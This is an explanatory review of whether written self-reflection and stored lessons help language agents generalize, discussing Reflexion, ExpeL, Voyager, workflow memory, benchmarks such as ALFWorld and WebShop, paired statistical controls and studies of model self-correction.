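# Does written self-reflection make language agents generalize better or worse?

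## How agents learn from their own notes, and how generalization is measured

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions to reach a goal. The program gives the model a text containing standing instructions, the task and the result of the last action. The model replies with its next action, such as a click on a web page or a few lines of code. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again, until the task is over or the agent reaches its step limit. Since 2023, researchers have also built agents that write notes about their own attempts and read them before later tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether the notes help on tasks the agent has not seen before.

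Nothing inside the model changes when it reads such a note. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and they determine how the model responds to any given text. Retraining on new experience alters them, but, as the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it takes a lot of computation, can erase older abilities and is hard to undo. A note costs a little text, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. It works because the response depends on the text as well as on the weights. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the agent's choice at step t as

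$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, I for the standing instructions, o_t for what the agent observes, and m_t for what the program has fetched from memory. The model uses these to compute a probability for each possible action, and the action a_t is sampled from those probabilities. Changing m_t shifts the probabilities even when θ stays fixed.

An agent's score can depend heavily on what it sees of its own past. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games tripled with no change to the model itself. One setting retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the text as it grew long. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The settings affected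 memory within a single game, so the result is not evidence that lessons transfer between tasks.

### The learning cycle

Learning from notes has six steps: attempt, score, write, store, retrieve and act. A model called the actor attempts a task, producing a trajectory, the full record of observations, actions and outcome. An evaluator then scores the attempt. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a game's success signal, or another language model that reads the trajectory and judges it. Next, a reflector, often the same model with a different prompt, writes a note. The note is a reflection if it explains why the attempt went as it did and what to do differently. "Lesson" is a broader term for any reusable written statement drawn from past attempts, whether it concerns one task or many.

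The program stores the lesson outside the model. When a new task comes in, it searches the store and copies what looks relevant into the prompt. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, ranked stored entries by how closely their text resembled the new task, or a short plan for it, and gave the agent the top three. The actor then works with the lessons in its prompt, and its new trajectory can be used for another round of reflection. Some systems add consolidation, in which a model merges or rewrites the stored entries into more general ones. Others, such as the early system Reflexion, have the agent reflect between repeated attempts at a single task.

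Each step can fail separately. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four conditions: the lesson has to remain in the store, reach the prompt, enter into the agent's reasoning and improve the result. A system can meet the first two and still gain nothing. It can also perform worse, because errors persist in memory too, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. A mistaken lesson can do more harm than an ordinary mistake, since it can make the agent fail every task for which the program retrieves it.

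### One episode in four forms

What agents store varies a good deal. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated household for agents that type commands and read what happens. In an invented episode in that style, an agent must put a hot potato on the dining table. It finds a potato in the fridge, carries it to the table and tries to heat it there. The simulator returns the message that nothing happens, its standard output for a command that does not work. The agent tries once more, then takes the potato to the microwave, heats it and puts it on the table, solving the task with some wasted steps.

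| Form | What the store then holds |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Task: put a hot potato on the dining table. Go to fridge 1; open fridge 1 (potato 1 inside); take potato 1; go to dining table 1; heat potato 1 (nothing happens); heat potato 1 (nothing happens); go to microwave 1; heat potato 1 with microwave 1 (works); go to dining table 1; put potato 1 on dining table 1 (task complete). |
| Workflow | Goal: heat an object and deliver it. Find the object, take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to the destination, put it down. |
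| General insight | Some actions work only at the right appliance. If a command has no effect, check where you are before you repeat it. |
| Executable skill | `def heat_and_place(obj, dest): find(obj); take(obj); go_to("microwave"); heat(obj); go_to(dest); put(obj, dest)` |

Kim and colleagues compared raw trajectories, workflows and insights with summaries, each of which is a paragraph on what the agent did and why it succeeded or failed. The workflow and the function in the table are both skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load for a later task. A collection of skills is a skill library. An agent with raw-trajectory memory sees only entries like the one in the top row, which haven't been turned into general advice.

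The trajectory contains the evidence, including the two failed commands, but it also records that this potato was in this fridge, which is of no use in the next kitchen. The insight leaves out both the fridge and the microwave, so an agent that reads it still has to work out which appliance heats things. The function removes that step but assumes there is a microwave. The reflector might also have drawn a different conclusion from the same record, such as that potatoes are kept in fridges, because it can't tell from one episode which details are accidental and which hold generally.

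### Transfer distance

How useful a lesson is depends on how similar the new task is to the one that produced it. If the agent repeats the same task, such as heating the same potato in the same kitchen, any lesson helps, even the potato's location, and the agent may succeed largely by remembering the answer. In a new instance of the task, such as heating an egg in a kitchen the agent has never seen, the potato's location no longer helps, but the steps for heating food still apply.

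The workflow fails on a new task type. If the agent has to cool a tomato and put it on the counter, going to the microwave is a mistake, though the insight about appliances still helps. In a new domain, such as ordering shoes from a web shop, there are no appliances, and only the advice about commands that have no effect might still be useful.

A test at any of the last three distances needs held-out tasks, which are tasks that played no part in writing or selecting the lessons. If a researcher produces ten sets of lessons and keeps the one that scores best on the test tasks, those tasks are no longer held out. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) avoids this by fixing three groups in advance: 16 tasks to learn from, 12 for screening candidate lessons, and 86 that stay unused until the end.

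Distance from the source task is an incomplete measure, because a task can resemble the source closely but differ in the one respect that matters. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) includes such look-alike tasks. In its example, an agent writing database queries has learned to replace "greater than 18" with "greater than or equal to 18" when a request asks for people aged at least 18. The next request asks for people strictly above 18, so the old correction is now an error. In the household example, the look-alike is a request for a cold potato on the dining table.

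### The common benchmarks

Five test environments come up again and again in this literature.

- ALFWorld has six types of household task, with 3,553 tasks for training and two test sets, one of 140 tasks in familiar rooms and one of 134 in new rooms.
- Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, simulate an online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that matches a written request in type, features, options and price.
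- Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, set 30 elementary-school science tasks in a text simulation, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, and vary the objects and rooms to make 7,200 versions.
- AppWorld, as *Position* (2026) describes it, imitates nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify and sets 750 tasks that the agent solves by writing code to operate them.
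- ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, which began with coloured grids and, in the edition that the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces, consists of small games without instructions or a stated goal.

These benchmarks test different degrees of generalization. The unseen rooms in Shridhar and colleagues' benchmark use the same six task types as training, so in the terms used here a good score on them shows only transfer to new instances, although the paper describes them as a measure of out-of-distribution generalization. AppWorld has a challenge set with apps that appear only at test time, which comes closer to a new task type. In ARC-AGI-3, every game must differ from all the others, so a lesson from one game is of little use in the next, but the levels within a game build on each other.

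Difficulty also matters, because a lesson can help only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail. Frontier systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in a set-up that lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December with a special test set-up. When a model already solves a benchmark without lessons, adding them can only lower its score or leave it unchanged. Old results from weak models may therefore overstate how much lessons would help a strong one.

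### Rescued tasks and broken tasks

The gain from lessons is the agent's success rate with them minus its success rate without them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* has the same quantity in mind when it compares a "stateful" agent with one whose memory the experimenter has reset. If both runs cover the same N tasks, only the tasks whose outcome changes contribute to the difference. Pu and colleagues count a task as rescued if the agent fails it without memory and solves it with memory, and as broken if the reverse happens. With R rescued and B broken tasks, the gain is

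$$G = \frac{R - B}{N}$$

Suppose lessons rescue 12 of 100 held-out tasks and break 8. The gain is 4 percentage points. To see how far to trust it, score each task +1 if rescued, −1 if broken and 0 otherwise, and take the standard error of the average. Writing r and b for the two shares, 0.12 and 0.08,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r + b - (r - b)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.0016}{100}} \approx 0.045$$

The standard error is about 4.5 points, which is more than the 4-point gain, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +13. The 20 tasks that changed outcome split 12 to 8, and 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time. Without pairing, two separate samples of 100 tasks with success rates near 50% would give a larger standard error, about 7 points. Even with pairing, a 4-point gain would need around 500 tasks to reach twice its standard error at these rates of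 rescue and breakage. Kim and colleagues drew 100 tasks from each of their larger benchmarks, and ALFWorld's unseen set has 134, so the example is close to ordinary practice.

The net figure also doesn't show how many tasks the lessons rescued and how many they broke. Lessons that rescue 4 tasks and break none produce the same gain as lessons that rescue 12 and break 8, but someone deploying the agent would much prefer the former. Pu and colleagues paired runs on 120 tasks in each of five domains, using agents that ran on gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two models well below the best of 2026. ReasoningBank, a system that extracts strategies from past attempts, had net changes of +5, +4, +4, −5 and +5 tasks, a total gain of 13 in 600. Their own system, CounterMem, which stores corrections that a test or proof checker has confirmed, gained 94. In formal verification (proving that a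 program meets its specification), however, CounterMem rescued 17 tasks and broke 11. By the formula above, that is a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 4.4.

This kind of harm, in which a lesson makes the agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, is called negative transfer. Even lessons that have helped before can cause it. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that neither relevance nor past success guarantees that a memory is useful now. But counting the tasks an agent solves without lessons and fails with them measures negative transfer only roughly, because language models give different answers on different runs. For example, if the agent has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks in a set of 100, then between two runs without lessons, on average ten of those tasks will change from failure to success and ten from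 success to failure. Running the agent repeatedly without memory shows how many such changes to expect by chance.

The standard error leaves out another source of luck because it treats the lessons as fixed. A different batch of source tasks, or the same batch in another order, would have produced different lessons, so Pu and colleagues ran one of their experiments with five orderings of the source tasks.

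### What each control rules out

The no-memory baseline must be the same agent on the same tasks, with an empty store as the only difference, to avoid crediting lessons for what the model could do anyway. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compares agents that write a skill after each whole task with agents that write one after each subtask. The subtask agents have an extra planning prompt, which might help by itself, so each kind of agent gets its own baseline without skills.

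Retrying without reflection, with the same number of attempts, controls for the benefit of extra tries. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time will solve it at least once in two independent tries 64% of the time, so a method that lets the agent reflect and try again would gain 24 points even if the reflection had no effect. For lessons that pass between tasks, the equivalent control is extra computation. Pu and colleagues had the model produce five candidate answers and used a second model call to choose one. This used 8.2 to 10.0 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), against 2.9 to 4.8 million for CounterMem, and scored lower on average than CounterMem in all four combinations of agent and model. However, the second model call could not consult the checker, and a control that let the checker choose the answer would have been harder to beat.

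Researchers can test whether written reflection adds anything by comparing it with a raw trajectory placed in the prompt. An agent can imitate a past solution directly, so if the raw trajectory helps as much as the written lesson, the reflection was unnecessary. The comparison is fair only if the two are about the same length.

Human-written skills can be compared with an agent's own notes in the same format. If an expert's instructions help and the agent's own do not, the problem is how the agent writes them. If neither helps, the agent using them may be ignoring the advice, or it may have failed for some reason other than a lack of knowledge.

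Some studies also give the agent lessons from other tasks, to test whether the content of the advice matters or just its presence. With gpt-oss-120b, Pu and colleagues found gains of 18.5 and 8.2 points for their two agent designs when the records matched the decision, and losses of about one point when the records were shuffled. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* reports gains of nine to seventeen points on its 86 held-out tasks and argues that generic prompting cannot explain them, because the agents loaded the stored skills on nearly all of these tasks. This shows that the text of the skills reached the prompt, but a shuffled control would test more directly whether their content produced the gains.

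An agent may do better with matched notes than with shuffled ones only because the shuffled notes hurt its performance, so a test also needs a comparison with no notes. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with no notes as with matched ones. The comparison covered only four tasks, all on energy systems, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

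### Three views

Researchers who have run these comparisons disagree. Some think lessons carry over to new tasks, because agents keep failing for the same few reasons, which a written rule can remove. Others think lessons overfit by turning incidental details of past tasks into rules, so an agent that follows them does worse than it would with no stored notes. A third group thinks the gains are often real but come from something other than the lesson, such as extra attempts, a past solution to copy or the evaluator's feedback.

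## Reflection between repeated attempts at the same task

Much of the early evidence for written reflection comes from agents that never applied a lesson to a different task. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested such agents with models that are long out of date, but researchers still use its method as a standard comparison for new memory systems.

### The Reflexion algorithm

Reflexion applies the learning cycle described earlier to a single task, in a loop:

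1. The actor attempts the task. In the household tests it used ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory, usually as a plain success or failure.
3. After a failure, the reflector receives the trajectory, the score and its earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The program adds it to the memory, which holds only the latest one to three reflections.
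5. The program resets the task to its starting state, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of trials. Step 3 is the hardest because a failure signal after thirty actions doesn't identify the action that caused the failure. The reflector has to work that out from the trajectory.

The evaluator differed by task. In ALFWorld, a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. In HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its code against them.

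### The results of 2023

With GPT-3 as the actor, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retrying, counting a task as solved once any trial succeeded. The baseline agent also retried after failures but didn't reflect. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower, so extra tries alone don't explain the result.

Shinn and colleagues used 100 HotPotQA questions to test whether a written reflection helps an agent beyond the record of its last attempt. They gave one agent only its most recent trajectory and another both its trajectory and a reflection on it. The second agent answered eight more questions correctly.

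Their most informative experiment used GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. When it reflected without running tests, it fell to 52%, because it couldn't tell which of its programs were already correct and broke some of them by editing. When it ran tests but didn't reflect, it stayed at 60%, because the tests exposed errors that its repairs didn't fix. With both tests and reflection, it reached 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment suggests that tests and reflection help only in combination, but doesn't establish it.

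Reflexion did not always help. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were not useful. They concluded that the method can't solve tasks that need a lot of exploration. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1% because the tests that the model wrote were unreliable. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop ends as soon as a program passes. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%. The weak open model starchat-beta solved 26% of HumanEval with or without reflection.

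### The desk lamp

One ALFWorld episode in the paper shows what a reflection can contain. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it went to desk 1, where it saw both a mug and a desk lamp. It took the mug, then planned a search for a lamp even though it had just seen one. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried twice to use it. The trial failed.

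In the reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. On the second trial, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp, completing the task in three actions.

The reflection wrongly attributes the failure to the order of the search. The agent ignored the advice about order on the second trial, when it took the mug before it used the lamp. Its real mistakes were to overlook a lamp it had just seen and then to imagine one on desk 2. But the reflection also correctly records that the lamp is on desk 1, and the agent needs only that fact to succeed in the same bedroom.

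The same reflection is useless in another room where the lamp stands on a shelf, because the location is wrong and the advice about order would not stop the agent from overlooking the lamp again. A lesson that might carry over is to check what is already in view before looking elsewhere. The successful retry can't show whether the reflector has found such a lesson, because the agent would have succeeded with or without it.

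Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks when the agent could retry each task in the same room. This shows that Reflexion helps with retries, but not whether it helps the agent in a room it hasn't seen. A retry can succeed through luck or a remembered detail, and neither makes an agent better at new tasks. ALFWorld's test set of new rooms also has 134 tasks, but a room is no longer new to the agent by the second trial.

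Models may often diagnose their failures poorly. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that reflection raised every tested model's pass rate on an open-ended writing task, but 85% of 567 attempts after reflection repeated the original kind of failure.

### How much comes from simply trying again

Shinn and colleagues reported that their HotPotQA baselines never solved a question on a retry after failing it at first. If that held generally, luck would explain little of the improvement across retries. But when Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini in *VRL-Bench*, the agent without memory solved 36% of 100 questions on the first trial and 50% by the fifth, while the agent with reflections reached 49%.

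By its final attempt, the agent had solved 76.1% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks with reflections and 74.6% without. It solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them. By the formula for paired runs given earlier, the 1.5-point gain has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

Bai and colleagues think reflection has a drawback because it commits the agent to one account of the failure. In one of their WebShop examples, two agents shared a failed first trial. The one without memory looked at a different product and succeeded on its second try, while the one with a reflection failed all five of its remaining trials. They also hid the stored reflections from the agent on a random quarter of its trials. On ALFWorld that version scored highest, at 81.3%, although the interval for its final lead over plain retrying includes zero.

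Their main experiment used three newer, small models, with up to six trials per task. MiniWoB is a collection of short computer-control tasks.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry only | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry only | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

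The table covers 640 MiniWoB cases and 100 WebShop requests per model. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano has a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points, so the method's failure on WebShop in 2023 was not permanent. But GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse on both benchmarks with reflection.

The two benchmarks also differ in how far a reflection has to transfer. Each WebShop retry repeats the same request, while each MiniWoB trial is a new instance of the same kind of task, so remembered details are less useful there. Reflection changed WebShop scores by −4 to +16 points and MiniWoB scores by only −1.3 to +3.4. We would expect this from the desk-lamp example, though plain retrying already solved over 80% of MiniWoB and left less room for improvement.

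The same researchers then asked the model to budget its remaining trials between repairing the failed plan and trying different ones. This beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although both intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. Some of the harm from reflection therefore seems to come from following one explanation too closely.

Results in programming are similarly mixed. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo five times on the 164 problems of HumanEval. A single attempt solved 89.6% on average, Reflexion 87.8%, and up to five plain retries 92.0%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, with each retry increased the figure to 93.2%. Reflexion also cost more than either kind of retrying. The comparison isn't entirely even, since Reflexion had at most two iterations and relied on tests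 that the model wrote, while the retry agents could use example tests supplied with the problems. Still, it shows that a high HumanEval score doesn't prove that reflection helped. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that repairing a program doesn't always beat writing new ones from scratch with the same budget.

Repairing failed code works better with stronger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave models the error messages from failed HumanEval tests, let them repair their code up to four times, and compared the results with five independent attempts. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 79.9% of problems with independent attempts and 76.8% with repair. Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% with independent attempts and 93.3% with repair. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, while Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. The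 repairs ran at temperature zero and the independent attempts at 0.8, so the feedback was not the only difference.

Arimbur also varied how much the model wrote before each repair, a setup similar to the Rust experiment. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points over two repairs when it was given only the error message and a request for a fix. It gained 11.0 points when it first explained the bug in a sentence or two, and 12.2 when it reasoned step by step. The model's starting score varied by up to 3 points between these runs, so part of the difference is noise.

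Two recent studies found larger benefits. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write algorithms for optimization problems, and a judge explains why it rejects an attempt. With reflection, 117 of 176 retries succeeded (66%), compared with 110 of 281 (39%) when the agent started afresh. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 61 without it, but GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with it and 76 without. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were solutions that fell short of the required quality, and reflection helped most when the judge had named a specific defect. The reflecting agents also saw their previous program, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the program from the effect of the advice.

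*RMSWeb* (2026) had agents retry more than 1,500 web tasks after one failed attempt at each. By the fifth round, agents with reflections had solved 33.6% of the tasks at least twice, compared with 20.9% for agents without them. A teacher model guided the retries in both groups, so the result may not hold for an agent working alone.

### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In all these experiments, a source outside the model, such as a test, a judge or the environment, indicated when an attempt had failed. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that this signal explained much of the reported success. In Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, the program used the correct answer to decide whether the agent should try again, but an agent in real use would not have that answer available.

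The study tested models with and without correct-answer labels. With labels, the program stopped as soon as the answer was right. Without them, the model reviewed every answer and decided whether to change it. GSM8K contains school math problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two revisions, with labels | Two revisions, no labels |
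|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Correctness labels can raise an agent's score even if it guesses at random after a wrong answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so four remain after one wrong answer. Two random guesses among those four would find the right one half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual accuracy with labels was 89.7%, so reflection may have contributed little.

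Without labels, accuracy fell because the models could not judge their own answers reliably. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. With the mildest of three prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by only one question in 200 on each benchmark after two revisions.

Huang and colleagues also argued that self-correction, which uses several model calls, should be compared with other methods that use the same number. On GSM8K, copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. Their other criticism was that some gains came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task where the text had to include given concepts, earlier researchers had raised coverage from 44% to 67% by asking the model to find the missing ones. Telling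 the model at the start to include all the concepts gave 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

Whether self-correction helps depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested mostly newer models without outside feedback and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gain came on SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On harder general reasoning questions, that share reached 13%. The study compared the revised answer only with the first one, not with a vote over several answers, so it didn't control for the extra computation that revision uses.

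How good the model already is matters as well. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,r - a\,h$$

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if a is below r/(r + h). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. That sounds like a good trade, but the break-even point is 86.6% and the model started at 89.3%, so it lost 1.1 points. At a starting accuracy of 50%, the same two rates would have produced a gain of almost 15 points. Across 29 open models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. A stronger model therefore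 has to be much more careful about its right answers if a second look is to pay off.

Models trained to reason at length before answering already check their work, but the checks rarely change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the checks made after a model's first answer left that answer unchanged. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

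Part of the difficulty may be that the model is reading its own error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models correct the same mistake less often when it is presented as their own output than when it is presented as someone else's. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removes most of this gap in 14 open models. This suggests that the models often can find the error but don't.

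The strongest evidence against ruling out self-correction altogether comes from mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof and improve it. They then prompted the same model to act as a strict grader and list every error and gap without fixing any. The model used this list to revise the proof, and the cycle repeated until the proof passed five checks in a row or the system stopped without an accepted proof. The models had no tools and no access to the answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked the best, the models scored between 21% and 38%.

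Six problems is a small sample, and Huang and Yang didn't match the amount of computation. But the evaluation group MathArena tested the Gemini version on a university competition held after the code was public, and it scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes later systems with the same design, including DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained the verifier, and Aletheia, which extended the approach to research mathematics. The method suits proofs because a proof contains everything needed to check it. An agent in a web shop, however, can't learn from rereading its trajectory whether a product it never opened would have matched the request.

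## The case that written lessons carry over to new tasks

The argument for transfer is that a sentence can state the cause of a failure and leave out the incidental details. In one episode from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, a customer-service agent had to exchange an item from an order. It entered the original item's identifier instead of the replacement's, and the shop's software accepted the incorrect request. A second model read the record and added a rule to look up the new variant's identifier before requesting an exchange. The rule mentions no customer, order or product, so it applies to any exchange. With the rule in memory, the agent completed a similar exchange that had not been used to write the rule.

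The reflector has an advantage over the actor because it has information about how the attempt ended. Its advice can also be short, because the actor already has much of the knowledge it needs about shops, kitchens and code, and often needs only a reminder to use it. If agents mostly fail for a few recurring reasons, a few sentences should prevent failures on many tasks that look quite different. In that case, lessons should still help on new types of task, and general lessons should help more than detailed ones.

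### From stored programs to stored advice

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems to carry experience between tasks, stored that experience as code. It had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. GPT-4 set itself increasingly difficult tasks, wrote code for each one and revised it when it failed. Once another copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the system stored the code as a skill, which later skills could call. For a new task, the agent received the five skills whose descriptions matched best.

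To test the skill library, Wang and colleagues emptied Voyager's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three trials of each. The library hardly affected whether the agent succeeded, which it did in all 12 trials with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. But the agent needed only 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library, depending on the task, compared with 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, another agent running on GPT-4, failed all 12 trials on its own and succeeded in 4 when it could use Voyager's skills. All of the tasks were still in Minecraft, where code that mines iron in one world also works in another.

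*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stores written advice instead of code. The agent practises on training tasks and retries its failures with Reflexion. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and edits a list of insights by adding, rewriting, or voting for or against them. Each insight starts with a score of two, and the program deletes it if votes against it bring the score to zero. GPT-4 can therefore use later episodes to remove an insight it drew from an unrepresentative episode, but an insight that receives no votes stays on the list.

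At test time, the agent gets one attempt per task, with all the insights and a few successful trajectories from similar tasks in its prompt. With GPT-3.5 as the actor, this raised success from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Insights alone did better than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%), but worse on ALFWorld (50% against 55%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that answering HotpotQA's questions requires general habits of analysis, while ALFWorld's household tasks depend on exact sequences of actions. Some general advice still helped with the household tasks. For example, one insight was to consider an object's typical use when searching for it, and the agent then looked for a pan on the stove instead of in the drawers.

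Zhao and colleagues also tried the HotpotQA insights on FEVER, a new type of task in which the agent uses Wikipedia to check whether a claim is true. Success rose from 63% to 70% after GPT-4 rewrote the insights for FEVER using some worked examples of the task. When GPT-4 rewrote them without the examples, the agent reached only 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. No agent in the comparison used advice that GPT-4 wrote from the examples alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from experience with HotpotQA.

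When Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the reflections that the agent had written between retries, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost back to the baseline. They suspect that false statements in the reflections misled GPT-4. A reflection on a failure alone may be a wrong guess, as in the desk-lamp episode, whereas a successful attempt at the same task is evidence of what the failed attempt lacked.

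*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that saves procedures for using websites. From each attempt that a judge model rates as successful, GPT-4 extracts short routines, such as searching for a product, and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes `{product-name}`. Later routines can build on earlier ones. For example, the agent first learned to find a place on a map by its name, then extended that routine to find the place's zip code.

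They tested it on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on shopping sites, forums, maps and other websites. With workflows and GPT-4, the agent solved 35.5%. The best earlier agent without human-written instructions for these sites had solved 23.5%, and a version of it that read pages in the same format as the new agent solved 15.0%. WebArena generates several tasks from each template, so an agent can solve many of them by close analogy. They also ran the test with only one task per template, 197 tasks, and the agent solved 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% without. This is good evidence that workflows help with more than rewordings of the same task, though the agent always reused them on the website where it had learned them.

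The results on Mind2Web, where an agent has to predict each action in a recorded web task, are much weaker. On websites from unfamiliar domains, the share of correct steps rose from 18.6% to 35.5%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.7%. The agent wrote the workflows it used here during the test, from tasks on the same websites. With workflows from the training websites instead, it got 32.6% of steps and 0.7% of whole tasks right. The baseline was a different agent with a different prompt format, so even the gain in correct steps may not come from memory.

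*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) compared several memory systems more fairly by running them on the same agent. With newer models, workflows helped much less. On 684 WebArena tasks, they raised the success rate by 3.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Mind2Web's 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains, they slightly lowered the share of correct steps for both Gemini models.

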